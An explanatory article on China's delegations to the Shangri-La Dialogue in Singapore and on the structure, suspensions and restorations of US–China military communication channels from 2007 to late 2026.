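# China at the Shangri-La Dialogue and the US–China military channel

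## The conference, China's defence minister and the ways the two militaries talk

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a yearly defence conference in Singapore, named after the hotel where delegates meet. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, has run it since 2002. Defence ministers, military chiefs and senior officials, most of them from Asia and the Pacific, come for a weekend around the start of June to give speeches and meet privately. The US defence secretary, whom the US government has called the Secretary of War since September 2025, attends most years. China's defence minister has attended five of the 23 editions up to 2026, and the two have met formally at some of them.

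Officials and journalists often treat such a meeting, or the lack of one, as a gauge of how well the two militaries are communicating. Whether it is a good gauge depends on what a Chinese defence minister can promise and how much the two militaries talk without the minister.

### How the Dialogue works

The IISS, not a government, convenes the Dialogue and draws up its programme. Singapore's government supports it, and companies help to pay for it (Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems were among the sponsors in 2024). John Chipman, who ran the institute for thirty years, proposed the idea in the late 1990s to Singapore's elder statesman Lee Kuan Yew, who replied "well, give it a go", according to The Strategist's *The Shangri-La dialogues* (2023), a column by a journalist who had covered 16 of the first 20 Dialogues. According to the same column, the Dialogue's British origins made China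 deeply suspicious in the early years.

The conference regularly draws intelligence chiefs, diplomats, analysts and weapons makers as well as ministers and generals (Kok and Torode, *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit*, 2026). The organiser's own report counted 581 delegates in 2024, from 50 national delegations and three international organisations, including 32 government ministers and 25 chiefs of defence. More than 300 journalists also attended (IISS, 2024). For 2026, Singapore's defence ministry expected 54 "ministerial-level" delegates from 44 countries (MINDEF, *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2026). That category is probably looser than "government ministers", so the two figures don't show that the delegates became more senior.

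There was no Dialogue in 2020 or 2021. The IISS cancelled the 2021 meeting because of COVID-19, and the host government supported the decision in MINDEF's *Statement on Cancellation of Shangri-La Dialogue 2021* (2021). The two-year gap in Chinese attendance therefore had nothing to do with Washington or Beijing.

A president or prime minister gives the keynote speech on the Friday evening. Plenary sessions for the whole conference fill Saturday and Sunday, and smaller parallel sessions cover narrower subjects. By custom, the US defence secretary speaks first on Saturday and China's minister speaks first on Sunday. According to The Strategist, only these two have a session to themselves, while other ministers speak in threes, so the two get much more time. Kanehara (2026), who attended with the Japan Coast Guard's delegation, reproduced that year's timetable in *IISS SHANGRI-LA DIALOGUE 23rd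 Asia Security Summit, Singapore*. The American session had 55 minutes, and most of the others had 90. The organisers had also set aside 55 minutes on Sunday for a session on China's partnerships in the region, but it was dropped from the programme at the conference.

Speakers take questions from the floor after their speeches, on the record and in front of the press. Speaking slots go to government officials, but almost anyone in the room may ask a question. In 2024, as the IISS report recounts, the Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos Jr took a question from Major General Xu Hui of China's National Defense University, who suggested that recent Philippine actions were putting regional peace at risk. A *Financial Times* journalist then asked whether it would cross a red line if the Chinese coastguard killed a Filipino sailor with water cannon. Marcos answered that a Filipino's death through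 a wilful act would be "very, very close" to an act of war. When asked the next morning, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, declined to say whether such a death would trigger America's treaty obligations to the Philippines.

Chinese ministers rarely go through such an ordeal, and this gives Beijing a reason to keep its minister at home that need not involve the United States. Before the 2026 Dialogue, foreign military attachés told Kok and Torode that they expected the Chinese delegation to face pointed questions about the purges of senior officers. Members of a delegation without a minister can still ask questions from the floor, as General Xu did in 2024, although the minister also attended that year.

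The Dialogue ends without a joint communiqué, so ministers have no text to negotiate and plenty of time to meet each other. They can use rooms at the hotel for two-country meetings, which typically last about half an hour, and a delegation may fit in fifteen or twenty. The IISS arranged 91 such meetings in 2024 and understood that many more took place without its help. A sideline meeting here means a formal one held at the venue but outside the programme, so a handshake or a chat over dinner does not count.

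Meeting in Singapore is attractive mostly because it requires little of either side. An official visit to another capital needs an invitation, a host and usually something to announce at the end. In Singapore both ministers are already in the same building and neither has travelled to see the other, which is particularly useful when their governments are on bad terms. A refusal is also conspicuous there, because a minister can't credibly claim to be too busy for a half-hour meeting with someone so close by.

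### A minister without command

The US defence secretary is directly below the president in the chain of command, and orders to American forces in the Pacific pass through the secretary. China's defence minister has no such place in the chain of command. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The minister's work is mainly diplomatic. He receives foreign counterparts, visits them and speaks for the armed forces abroad. On a typical trip, to London in November 2026, Admiral Dong Jun, minister since December 2023, discussed relations between the Chinese and British militaries with the British defence secretary (China Military Online, *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart*, 2026).

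The post used to carry more weight. Between 1982 and 2008 the minister was usually also a vice-chairman of the commission. Later ministers were ordinary members, who still served alongside Xi and the top generals. They also held the government rank of state councillor. Xinhua's *19th Shangri-La Dialogue kicks off in Singapore* (2022) introduced Wei Fenghe, who was minister two before Dong, as "State Councilor and Minister of National Defense". Dong came to office without the rank or a seat on the commission, and is the first defence minister to serve outside it.

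Dong was still outside the commission at the most recent Dialogue in May 2026, and the commission has since shrunk. On 28 August China removed two generals from it, Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, after investigations into suspected serious violations of discipline and law. That left two active members of a body that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). By 29 October the only member besides Xi was General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps to oversee discipline within the military, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported. Dong was still minister when he went to London three weeks later.

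Dong's lack of a seat on the commission is of limited importance. Even a minister who had one was only one of seven members and could not order a ship to keep its distance. Dong's disadvantage compared with earlier ministers is probably that he lacks regular access to Xi. Not having a seat also sets him apart less now that the commission has two members instead of seven, because nearly every other senior officer in China lacks one too.

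Dong can therefore deliver a message from an American secretary to Beijing, bring one to the meeting and confirm what Beijing has already decided, but he can't settle an operational question himself. If the Americans wanted a uniformed counterpart with a place in the command, Zhang Shengmin would be the only candidate. A ministers' meeting still has some value because a Chinese minister is very unlikely to hold one without approval from above, so the fact that it takes place is informative even when the conversation isn't. Chinese military notices also place authority with the leaders rather than the minister, though in boilerplate language. The announcement of the London talks describes the two sides as delivering on the "consensus reached by the two heads of state", and Beijing uses nearly the same words about routine talks with the Americans.

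### The layers of the military channel

The military channel means all the regular ways the two armed forces talk. Ministers account for a small part of this contact, and the several layers below them differ a good deal in who takes part and how predictable they are.

Top-level contact dates back to January 1980, when Harold Brown became the first US defence secretary to visit Communist China. Defence ministers from the two countries have since met in each other's capitals and at conferences, and they also speak by telephone or video. These talks have no fixed timetable. The ministers tend to discuss large issues, above all Taiwan and the South China Sea, and which lower-level talks should go ahead.

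The Defence Policy Coordination Talks are the main yearly meeting of US and Chinese defence officials. They cover defence policy, regional disputes and plans for further contacts. In December 2025 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, received Major General Ye Jiang in Washington for the nineteenth round, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Allowing for years when the talks lapsed, the first round was probably in the mid- to late 2000s. Ye is deputy director of the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation. The Chinese side of these talks, several levels below the ministers, therefore comes from an office of the commission, on which China's defence minister has no seat.

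In January 1998 the US defence secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart Chi Haotian signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which set up a separate forum for safety at sea and in the air. Chi was also a vice-chairman of the commission, so in this case the Chinese signatory had a share in command. Under the agreement, officers with operational knowledge, many of them from the two navies and air forces, meet in working groups and an annual session to review recent encounters between ships and aircraft. The second working group of 2026 and that year's annual session were held together in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), and the two sides also discussed topics for the 2027 working group. Dong's talks in London took place on the second day.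 The MMCA is for reviewing incidents afterwards and would be of little use to a captain during a close encounter with a foreign ship.

The rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters are meant for captains and crews to use when the two sides meet. The two defence ministries agreed the rules in November 2014 and added an annex on aircraft in September 2015. Under them, commanders should make their intentions known by radio, keep a safe distance, and avoid actions such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other side. The rules have no conference of their own, and the two militaries review how they have worked at the MMCA's annual session, as they did in Shanghai.

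The theatre commanders' call is the newest form of contact and the closest to the forces. The PLA divides China and its surroundings among five theatre commands, including the Eastern, which faces Taiwan, and the Southern, which faces the South China Sea. On the American side, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command is responsible for the whole region. The first call, held by video in September 2024, was between Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command and General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theatre Command. The calls have no fixed schedule. They appeal to the Americans because a theatre commander, unlike the defence minister, commands ships and aircraft.

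Two further arrangements are for emergencies. The defence telephone link, which the two sides agreed to set up in 2008, is a secure line between the Pentagon and China's defence ministry. People often call it a hotline, but one side has to request a call and the other decides whether to take it. The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group exists partly because a call can go unanswered. In it, defence officials and officers discuss how they would reach each other in a crisis and how to prevent one. The group first met in October 2020, by video, and has met much less regularly than the MMCA.

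### What "suspended" means

Beijing or Washington sometimes cancels particular military talks or declines to schedule them, usually to protest against something the other has done. News reports often describe this as "cutting off military talks", though other channels can stay open. In August 2022, for instance, China's foreign ministry said it was cancelling talks between theatre commanders, the Defence Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings. It did not list the telephone link or the defence attachés, the officers posted to each country's embassy, who can go on carrying messages when every scheduled meeting has stopped.

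A suspension therefore applies only to the layers it names, and some layers can't be suspended in this sense. Crews can follow the 2014 rules even in a year when nobody meets to review them. The telephone link may work perfectly while one side leaves requests for a call unanswered, which for the other side has much the same effect as a broken line.

It can be hard to tell whether contact has been suspended or is just infrequent. The Defence Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA session are supposed to happen every year, so a missing round is easy to spot. Ministers and theatre commanders have no such schedule, so six months without a call between them could mean that one side refused or that nobody asked. Unless one government says which, the yearly meetings are better evidence of whether the channel is open.

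## Whom China has sent, year by year

China's delegations to the Dialogue are easier to follow than its military talks, because the defence ministry normally announces who will lead the delegation the day before the conference opens and the IISS publishes the programme. China declined to attend when the Dialogue began, according to E-International Relations' *The Shangri-La Dialogue 2012* (2012). It then sent only junior delegations until 2007, when it made "a policy decision to upgrade", according to Nigel Inkster of the IISS, quoted in Minnick's *China Expands Presence at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2008). The 2007 start date given in some news reports therefore applies only to senior delegations.

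| Year | Head of delegation | Post | Plenary speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Lt Gen Zhang Qinsheng | Deputy chief of the general staff | Yes |
| 2008 | Lt Gen Ma Xiaotian | Deputy chief of the general staff | Yes |
| 2009 | Lt Gen Ma Xiaotian | Deputy chief of the general staff | Probably |
| 2010 | Gen Ma Xiaotian | Deputy chief of the general staff | Probably |
| 2011 | Gen Liang Guanglie | Defence minister | Yes |
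| 2012 | Lt Gen Ren Haiquan | Vice-president, Academy of Military Sciences | Unclear |
| 2013 | Lt Gen Qi Jianguo | Deputy chief of the general staff | Yes |
| 2014 | Lt Gen Wang Guanzhong | Deputy chief of the general staff | Yes |
| 2015 | Adm Sun Jianguo | Deputy chief of the general staff | Probably |
| 2016 | Adm Sun Jianguo | Deputy chief, Joint Staff Department | Probably |
| 2017 | Lt Gen He Lei | Vice-president, Academy of Military Sciences | No |
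| 2018 | Lt Gen He Lei | Vice-president, Academy of Military Sciences | Probably not |
| 2019 | Gen Wei Fenghe | Defence minister | Yes |
| 2020–21 | No Dialogue | | |
| 2022 | Gen Wei Fenghe | Defence minister | Yes |
| 2023 | Gen Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Yes |
| 2024 | Adm Dong Jun | Defence minister | Yes |
| 2025 | Rear Adm Hu Gangfeng | Vice-president, National Defence University | No |
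| 2026 | Maj Gen Meng Xiangqing | Professor, National Defence University | No |

Ministers led five of these 18 delegations, deputy chiefs of staff led eight, and officers from the PLA's research academy and its university led the other five. The lower rate of five in 23 includes the early years, when China stayed away or sent junior people. A minister led the delegation only once in the twelve editions from 2007 to 2018, then four times in a row. Anyone who started following the conference in 2019 would naturally expect a minister.

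Bloomberg's *China Defense Minister Skips Singapore Forum Attended by Hegseth* (2025) made a small error in describing Dong Jun's absence that year as the first "since 2019". Wei Fenghe attended in 2019, the first of four consecutive editions with a minister, so the last edition without one was in 2018.

Rank has affected who speaks in plenary since at least 2017. That year the IISS's John Chipman told delegates that the PLA had accepted the institute's position that only people "of full ministerial rank" should speak there, according to the text in China Review News Agency's *IISS總裁致詞香格里拉對話會(英文)* (2017). Chinese deputy chiefs had spoken in plenary before then, so the IISS had either adopted the rule recently or waived it for China. The institute didn't apply the rule strictly in 2017 either. SAFTI MI's *The IISS Shangri-La Dialogue 2017* (2017), a library record of the proceedings, lists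 Pakistan's General Zubair Mahmood Hayat, a military chief rather than a minister, among the plenary speakers. China's He Lei spoke in a smaller session.

The table entries marked "probably" are inferences. Deputy chiefs spoke in 2007, 2008, 2013 and 2014, and most likely also spoke in the other years they attended. The rule makes it unlikely that He gave a plenary speech in 2018.

### Liang Guanglie and the officers who followed him

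The early deputy chiefs used the plenary for announcements as well as set speeches. In 2007 Zhang Qinsheng announced that China and the United States planned a defence hotline (China Daily, 2007). Ralph Cossa, an American analyst, told Minnick that Zhang had "avoided everything" when questioned and that Ma Xiaotian did rather better in 2008.

General Liang Guanglie became the first Chinese defence minister to attend in 2011, after a year of clashes between China and its neighbours. He met about a dozen foreign counterparts, according to Mulvenon's detailed account of the visit, *Give Us Another Chance?*. His delegation included Wei Fenghe, then a deputy chief of the general staff, who returned as minister in 2019.

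Liang's speech set out four principles for security cooperation, including that countries "should not engage in any alliance targeting at a third party", presumably a reference to the United States and its allies. He also complained of "Cold War mentality and power politics". He asked countries to accommodate each other's "core interest", in the singular, which Mulvenon took to mean Taiwan. When a delegate asked what China's core interests were, Liang listed its political system, its sovereignty and its development, and named no disputed territory. Mulvenon found the speech dull and thought it might have deepened distrust of China.

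In 2012 China sent Lieutenant General Ren Haiquan of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institution. Beijing told the IISS that "domestic priorities" had kept Liang at home. The Diplomat (2017) gave a more obvious motive, his uncomfortable reception in 2011, when Vietnamese and Philippine officials had criticised China over the South China Sea before he spoke. That is plausible, but E-International Relations noted that the defence ministers of Japan, South Korea, Russia and Vietnam also missed the 2012 Dialogue, so Liang's absence was less pointed than it looks. Ren was friendly. China Daily's *Proper handling of Sino-US ties key to regional, world peace* (2012) reported him as saying that the US defence secretary's speech showed how important Washington considered China.

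China again sent deputy chiefs from 2013 to 2016. Asked about Chinese patrols in the East and South China Seas, Lieutenant General Qi Jianguo called them "totally legitimate and uncontroversial", according to a news report reposted by the blog Rigthways.

Lieutenant General Wang Guanzhong spoke much more sharply in 2014 than Liang, who outranked him, had in 2011. The Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had criticised China earlier in the conference. *PLA LtGen Wang Guanzhong's Remarks—Scripted & "Unscripted"—at Shangri-La Dialogue* (Erickson, 2014) reproduces the IISS transcription of Wang's reply. Wang said he was departing from his script to give "some of my personal views". He accused the two men of coordinating a provocation against China and described Hagel's speech as "full of hegemony, full of words of threat and intimidation", but said he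 preferred Hagel's attitude to Abe's because it was more direct. He then returned to his prepared text.

In 2017 China again sent a lower-level delegation, led by Lieutenant General He Lei of the Academy of Military Sciences. The foreign ministry cited "work requirements" and denied that strained relations with Singapore were the reason. The PLA told Chipman that a major military reform was occupying the members of the Central Military Commission, and that it fully intended to send a four-star officer of commission rank in 2018. But He Lei came again that year. *China's defense diplomacy at Shangri-La Dialogue since 2007* (Wang, 2019) reports that he defended the deployment of troops and weapons on China's islands in the South China Sea as a matter of sovereignty. Wei Fenghe, a member of the commission, came in 2019.

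### What the ministers said from 2019 to 2024

Wei was blunter about Taiwan than Liang had been. In 2019 he said that "China must and will be reunified" and that the military would have to "fight at all costs" if anyone tried to split Taiwan from China, according to Shephard Media's *Shangri-La Dialogue*. On the trade dispute with the United States, he said China would keep the door open for talks but would fight to the end if Washington wanted a fight. In Baron and Peniston's *News from Shangri-La* (2019), Rory Medcalf, an Australian academic, called him "starkly confrontational" compared with the acting US defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan. Another Australian analyst admired the performance and thought it left the room equally enthralled and worried.

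In 2022 Wei repeated that China would fight over Taiwan, called on the United States to stop smearing and containing China, and presented China as a force for peace. According to Lau's *What message does China defence chief Li Shangfu have for Shangri-La Dialogue?*, delegates asked him 11 questions, disputing his account of the war in Ukraine, Chinese military transparency and the South China Sea.

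In 2023 Li Shangfu refused to meet Lloyd Austin in Singapore but spoke more gently about the United States. He said that a war between the two countries would be an unbearable disaster and that they should look for common ground. On Taiwan, he kept to Wei's position that the PLA would not hesitate if anyone tried to separate the island from China.

Dong Jun came in 2024 with 34 people, 29 of them from the PLA, according to *Multiple issues addressed in security meet* (Jiang, 2024). In 2014, Wang Guanzhong had brought a PLA delegation of 11. Dong said that anyone who dared to separate Taiwan from China would "only end up in self-destruction", as quoted in The Tribune's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), an article hostile to Beijing. He also said that China would not let any country or force create conflict and chaos in the region. He named nobody in that remark,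 but the United States was surely one of the countries he had in mind.

Chinese commentators were pleased with the visit. Zhao Xiaozhuo, who had attended ten Dialogues with the Chinese delegation, told Jiang it was "very important" for the minister to use the opportunity every year, but the minister has not been back since.

### The university delegations of 2025 and 2026

The heads of the next two delegations came from the National Defence University, which educates senior PLA officers. Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, one of its vice-presidents, spoke in 2025 at a parallel session on maritime security. Most of his remarks were conciliatory, and he complimented Britain at length. An Agence France-Presse journalist asked him whether China should have sent its defence minister, and he did not answer. After two more journalists raised the question, Hu replied that China sent delegations at different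 levels and that this was "a completely normal work arrangement", according to the transcript in IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025).

Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor, led what the ministry called a delegation of experts and scholars in 2026. His post is the most junior of any delegation head since 2007. At a parallel session on strategic stability, he proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would renounce the first use of nuclear weapons against one another. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, also reported his remarks on Taiwan, which he called "our red line" with "no room for compromise or negotiation". He was warmer about the United States, saying he hoped the two sides would act on the recent agreement between their presidents and stabilise military ties.

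No Chinese delegate spoke in plenary. The cancelled session on China's partnerships was still on the programme when Asia Media Centre (2026) previewed the event. On Thursday 28 May, the day Beijing announced Meng's delegation, Singapore's defence ministry counted six plenary sessions (Việt Nam News, *44 countries to attend 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore*, 2026), one fewer than on the earlier agenda. The IISS had probably kept the slot open for a minister and dropped it once it knew none was coming, even if delegates such as Kanehara heard about it only at the hotel.

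### Why no minister came

The defence ministry did not explain either absence, leaving outsiders to suggest reasons. In 2025 a reporter asked its spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, why China was sending a university delegation. He replied that China consistently took part in constructive dialogues to explain its vision and build trust (Guo, 2025, *Why didn't China send higher-ranking officials to attend 22nd Shangri-La Dialogue?*). Bloomberg reported that he also said China valued its defence relations with the United States and was open to communication at different levels. A year later another spokesman, Jiang Bin, said the scholars would aim to "build trust, clarify doubts, forge consensus and deepen cooperation" (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese military delegation attends Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore*).

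One explanation is that Dong did not want to face Pete Hegseth, who became US defence secretary in January 2025. William Choong of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore think tank, attributed the 2025 absence to China's reported reluctance to engage with Hegseth. The Dialogue would have been their first encounter, so this is possible, but the evidence is second-hand. For 2026, diplomats cited in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026) suggested that Beijing wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when Hegseth had called China a threat. By then Dong was willing to be seen with Hegseth. StratNews Global's *China's Defence Minister Skips Shangri-La Dialogue For Second Year Running* (2026) reports that the two had chatted through interpreters at a state banquet in Beijing earlier in May, and that the Chinese ministry publicised the exchange. Dong may have been happy to talk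 to Hegseth but unwilling to sit in the audience while Hegseth criticised China.

The purges offer another reason to avoid the question-and-answer session. On 7 May 2026, three weeks before the Dialogue, a court gave both Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu death sentences with a two-year reprieve for corruption. Such sentences normally become life imprisonment, in their case without parole. The two men had given three of the five speeches by Chinese defence ministers at the conference. Jennifer Parker, an Australian defence academic, called speaking in public "a poisoned chalice for any Chinese defence minister" in eNCA's *China leaders skip Asia defence summit headlined by US* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Reuters that China seemed to be trying to avoid tough questions. But Dong came and took questions in 2024, even though China had removed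 Li from office the previous October. The subject had become far more embarrassing by 2026, so this explanation fits that year better than 2025.

China also has its own conference, the Xiangshan Forum, which started in 2006, met every two years until 2012 and has been held in Beijing nearly every autumn since 2014. As host, China chooses the topics and speakers there, whereas the South China Sea comes up at every Dialogue. Benjamin Ho, in a June 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described Beijing's interest in the Dialogue as "lukewarm at best" and said that it relied on Xiangshan to set its own agenda. A Chinese military expert hinted to Guo that there was some reciprocity in whom China sent to Singapore, since everyone knew the level of delegate that Western countries sent to Beijing. The American record offers some support for this. The United States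 first sent a defence attaché to Xiangshan, later the head of its National Defense University, and from 2019 a deputy assistant secretary, well below a minister. But the forum was running throughout the years when Chinese ministers went to Singapore, so it can't explain why they stopped.

Choong attributed the minister's absence in 2026 to China's confidence. He told Agence France-Presse that China had "truly arrived as a major power" and did not need its minister to "brave a fusillade of questions". A headline summary for the Lowy Institute's *China shouldn't squander its chance at Shangri-La* similarly said that China had little to lose by staying away. This explanation is hard to test, because China was almost as powerful in 2024, when it sent Dong with a large delegation.

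Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel and a member of the 2026 delegation, thought there was little to explain. He told Reuters that ministers had missed the Dialogue before and that academics had previously led delegations. The table supports both points, and a minister led only one of the twelve delegations from 2007 to 2018. But those delegations had more senior leaders than the recent ones. A deputy chief of staff led most of them, and even the Academy of Military Sciences sent lieutenant generals, a rank above Hu and Meng. Zhou himself conceded that the level in 2026 was "relatively low".

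The most likely explanation combines several of these. Beijing has never much liked the Dialogue, and sending a minister to four editions had not become a settled custom, so it needed only a modest reason to stop. An untested American secretary may have been enough in 2025, and the sentencing of two former ministers was a stronger reason in 2026. These reasons don't explain why Beijing chose a professor over a deputy chief of staff, unless it also wanted to play down the conference itself.

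Some observers think China loses influence when its defence minister stays away. Ho argued that Beijing was conceding a "first-mover advantage" to Washington, which could tell the region what it expected of its partners without a Chinese minister there to offer an alternative. He pointed to the Japanese defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, who rejected Chinese accusations of "new militarism" by comparing Japan's forces with China's nuclear weapons and strategic bombers. Meng had attacked Japan's record, but in a parallel session. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, regretted the loss of frank talks in person. Bilahari Kausikan, a retired Singaporean diplomat, was less troubled. He saw the Dialogue's main purpose as keeping the United States engaged in Southeast Asia, and thought a Chinese minister would be "nice but not essential". Liang's visit in 2011 also gives reason to doubt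 Ho's argument, since he addressed the conference and, by Mulvenon's account, reassured nobody.

### What a delegation's rank can show

The rank of the Chinese delegation affects whether the two countries' defence ministers can meet in Singapore. If a professor leads it, the US defence secretary has no counterpart there, so a ministers' meeting is ruled out. The delegation will probably not get a plenary slot either. Listeners also have to guess how far its members speak for Beijing, a doubt Chong raised about the 2026 scholars. A defence minister who lacks command authority has limits too.

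Rank is a much less useful guide to policy. Meng took essentially the same position on Taiwan as the ministers, and the harshest attack on an American defence secretary in these years came from a lieutenant general. A low rank also may not be meant as a message to Washington. In 2017, if the PLA's explanation to Chipman was honest, the senior officers were busy with a reorganisation at home.

China's level of participation has been a poor guide to its relations with the United States, although Asia Media Centre called it "a barometer of its relationship with the West". China sent its defence minister in 2019, during a trade war, and in 2023, when Li would not meet Austin. In 2026, when Hegseth told the conference that relations with China were better than they had been in many years, China sent the delegation with the most junior head since 2007.

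## When military talks were cut off and resumed

China usually announces a break in military talks within days of the event that provoked it. Talks resume piecemeal, often without an announcement, so the start of a break is easier to date than its end. The provocation nearly always concerns Taiwan. In October 2008, for example, China halted exchanges over an American arms sale to Taiwan. It let them resume in February 2009, less than a year before the next break.

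### The 2010 break

On 29 January 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan worth about $6.4 billion, including Patriot missiles and Black Hawk helicopters. The next day China's defence ministry suspended planned military visits. The foreign ministry postponed some talks on arms control and strategic security and threatened sanctions against the companies involved.

Restoring military contacts took about a year. Michael Schiffer, a deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon, went to Beijing in September 2010 to discuss resuming them. The two sides met in Honolulu in October under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), and in December Ma Xiaotian, the general who had led China's delegation to that year's Dialogue, held talks at the Pentagon. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, visited Beijing in January 2011, after China had refused to host him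 the previous June.

Washington did not withdraw the sale. Gates arrived about a week before President Hu Jintao left for a state visit to Washington. Beijing wanted that visit to go smoothly, which probably did more to end the break than any American argument for talks. China reacted more mildly to the next large package, in September 2011, and senior defence talks went ahead that December.

### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

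Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022. The PLA began live-fire exercises around Taiwan, and on 5 August China's foreign ministry listed eight countermeasures. China cancelled the theatre commanders' talks, the Defence Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings, and suspended cooperation in five civilian areas, including climate change, drug control and the return of illegal migrants.

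China described the three military items as "cancelled" rather than "suspended", but all three eventually went ahead. The theatre commanders had not yet held a call, so China cancelled only a planned one. The other two talks were last held in late 2021 and missed their 2022 and 2023 rounds. The defence ministers resumed contact sooner, meeting in Cambodia in November 2022.

A Chinese balloon then drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. China said it was a civilian weather craft, while Washington called it a surveillance balloon. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already put off a trip to Beijing. The Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers straight after the shootdown, but Beijing declined, saying the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere.

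The balloon affair mainly prolonged an existing break in talks. It is often counted as a separate break, but China had little left to cancel by then.

### The restoration of 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to resume high-level military communication, the Defence Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings. They also agreed that theatre commanders would speak by telephone. Restoring every level of contact took ten months.

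| Layer | Last contact before | First contact after |
|---|---|---|
| Military chiefs | July 2022 | 21 December 2023 |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | September 2021 | 8–9 January 2024 |
| MMCA | December 2021 | 3–4 April 2024 |
| Defence ministers | November 2022 | 16 April 2024 |
| Theatre commanders | None | 10 September 2024 |

The military chiefs were General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his Chinese counterpart, General Liu Zhenli. Talks between the defense ministers may have resumed so late because China had no defense minister when Biden and Xi met. Li Shangfu had left office and Dong Jun had not yet taken over.

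The restored channel was soon under strain. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but diplomats ran those talks, and the military talks continued. In November Dong declined to meet his American counterpart in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called it the first breakdown in a year. The headline overstates the break, because the two militaries held their annual MMCA session that same month.

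Working-level talks also continued after the change of president in Washington. An MMCA working group met in Shanghai in April 2025, as Donald Trump was starting a trade war with China. The Defence Policy Coordination Talks were held in September 2024 and not again until December 2025. Neither government described the 15-month gap as a suspension, and it may have been due only to slow scheduling under a new administration.

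### The Washington summit and the unsigned memorandum

In 2026 the two militaries met fairly often. An MMCA working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, just as Meng Xiangqing's delegation of scholars was heading for Singapore. General Yang Zhibin, head of the Eastern Theatre Command, later led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada. His delegation met American representatives there, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

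Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that their militaries should keep up a regular dialogue to prevent crises, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They also agreed to keep searching for the remains of American soldiers in China.

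The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents.

The crisis communications working group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, was the obvious place to settle the text. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of the bureau that handles the Americas in the PLA's international cooperation office. They discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026),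 which relays the Pentagon's account. The group has not met every year, despite the title, since it began in 2020 and China counted this meeting as only its fourth.

Neither side mentioned the memorandum in its account of the meeting. On 13 November a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry about rumours that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the head of Indo-Pacific Command might soon visit China. The ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, neither confirmed nor denied them, saying only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on their exchanges (Ministry of National Defense, *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels*, 2026).

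Two days later the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited sources who said that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum. The two sides were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Russian magazine *Profil* summarised the report in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* ("The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents", 2026). If the unnamed sources are right, Washington was the slower party this time.

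They seem to have missed the deadline. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and agreed to draw up an "action plan" for US–China relations. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military memorandum. Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit the same day, where Xi called for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", Global Times reported. He would have been less likely to speak of "establishing" such mechanisms if he had just secured one with the Americans. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

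Officers at the MMCA session in Shanghai that week reviewed the 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. Neither government appears to have announced signing the new memorandum by early December 2026, so it was probably still unsigned.

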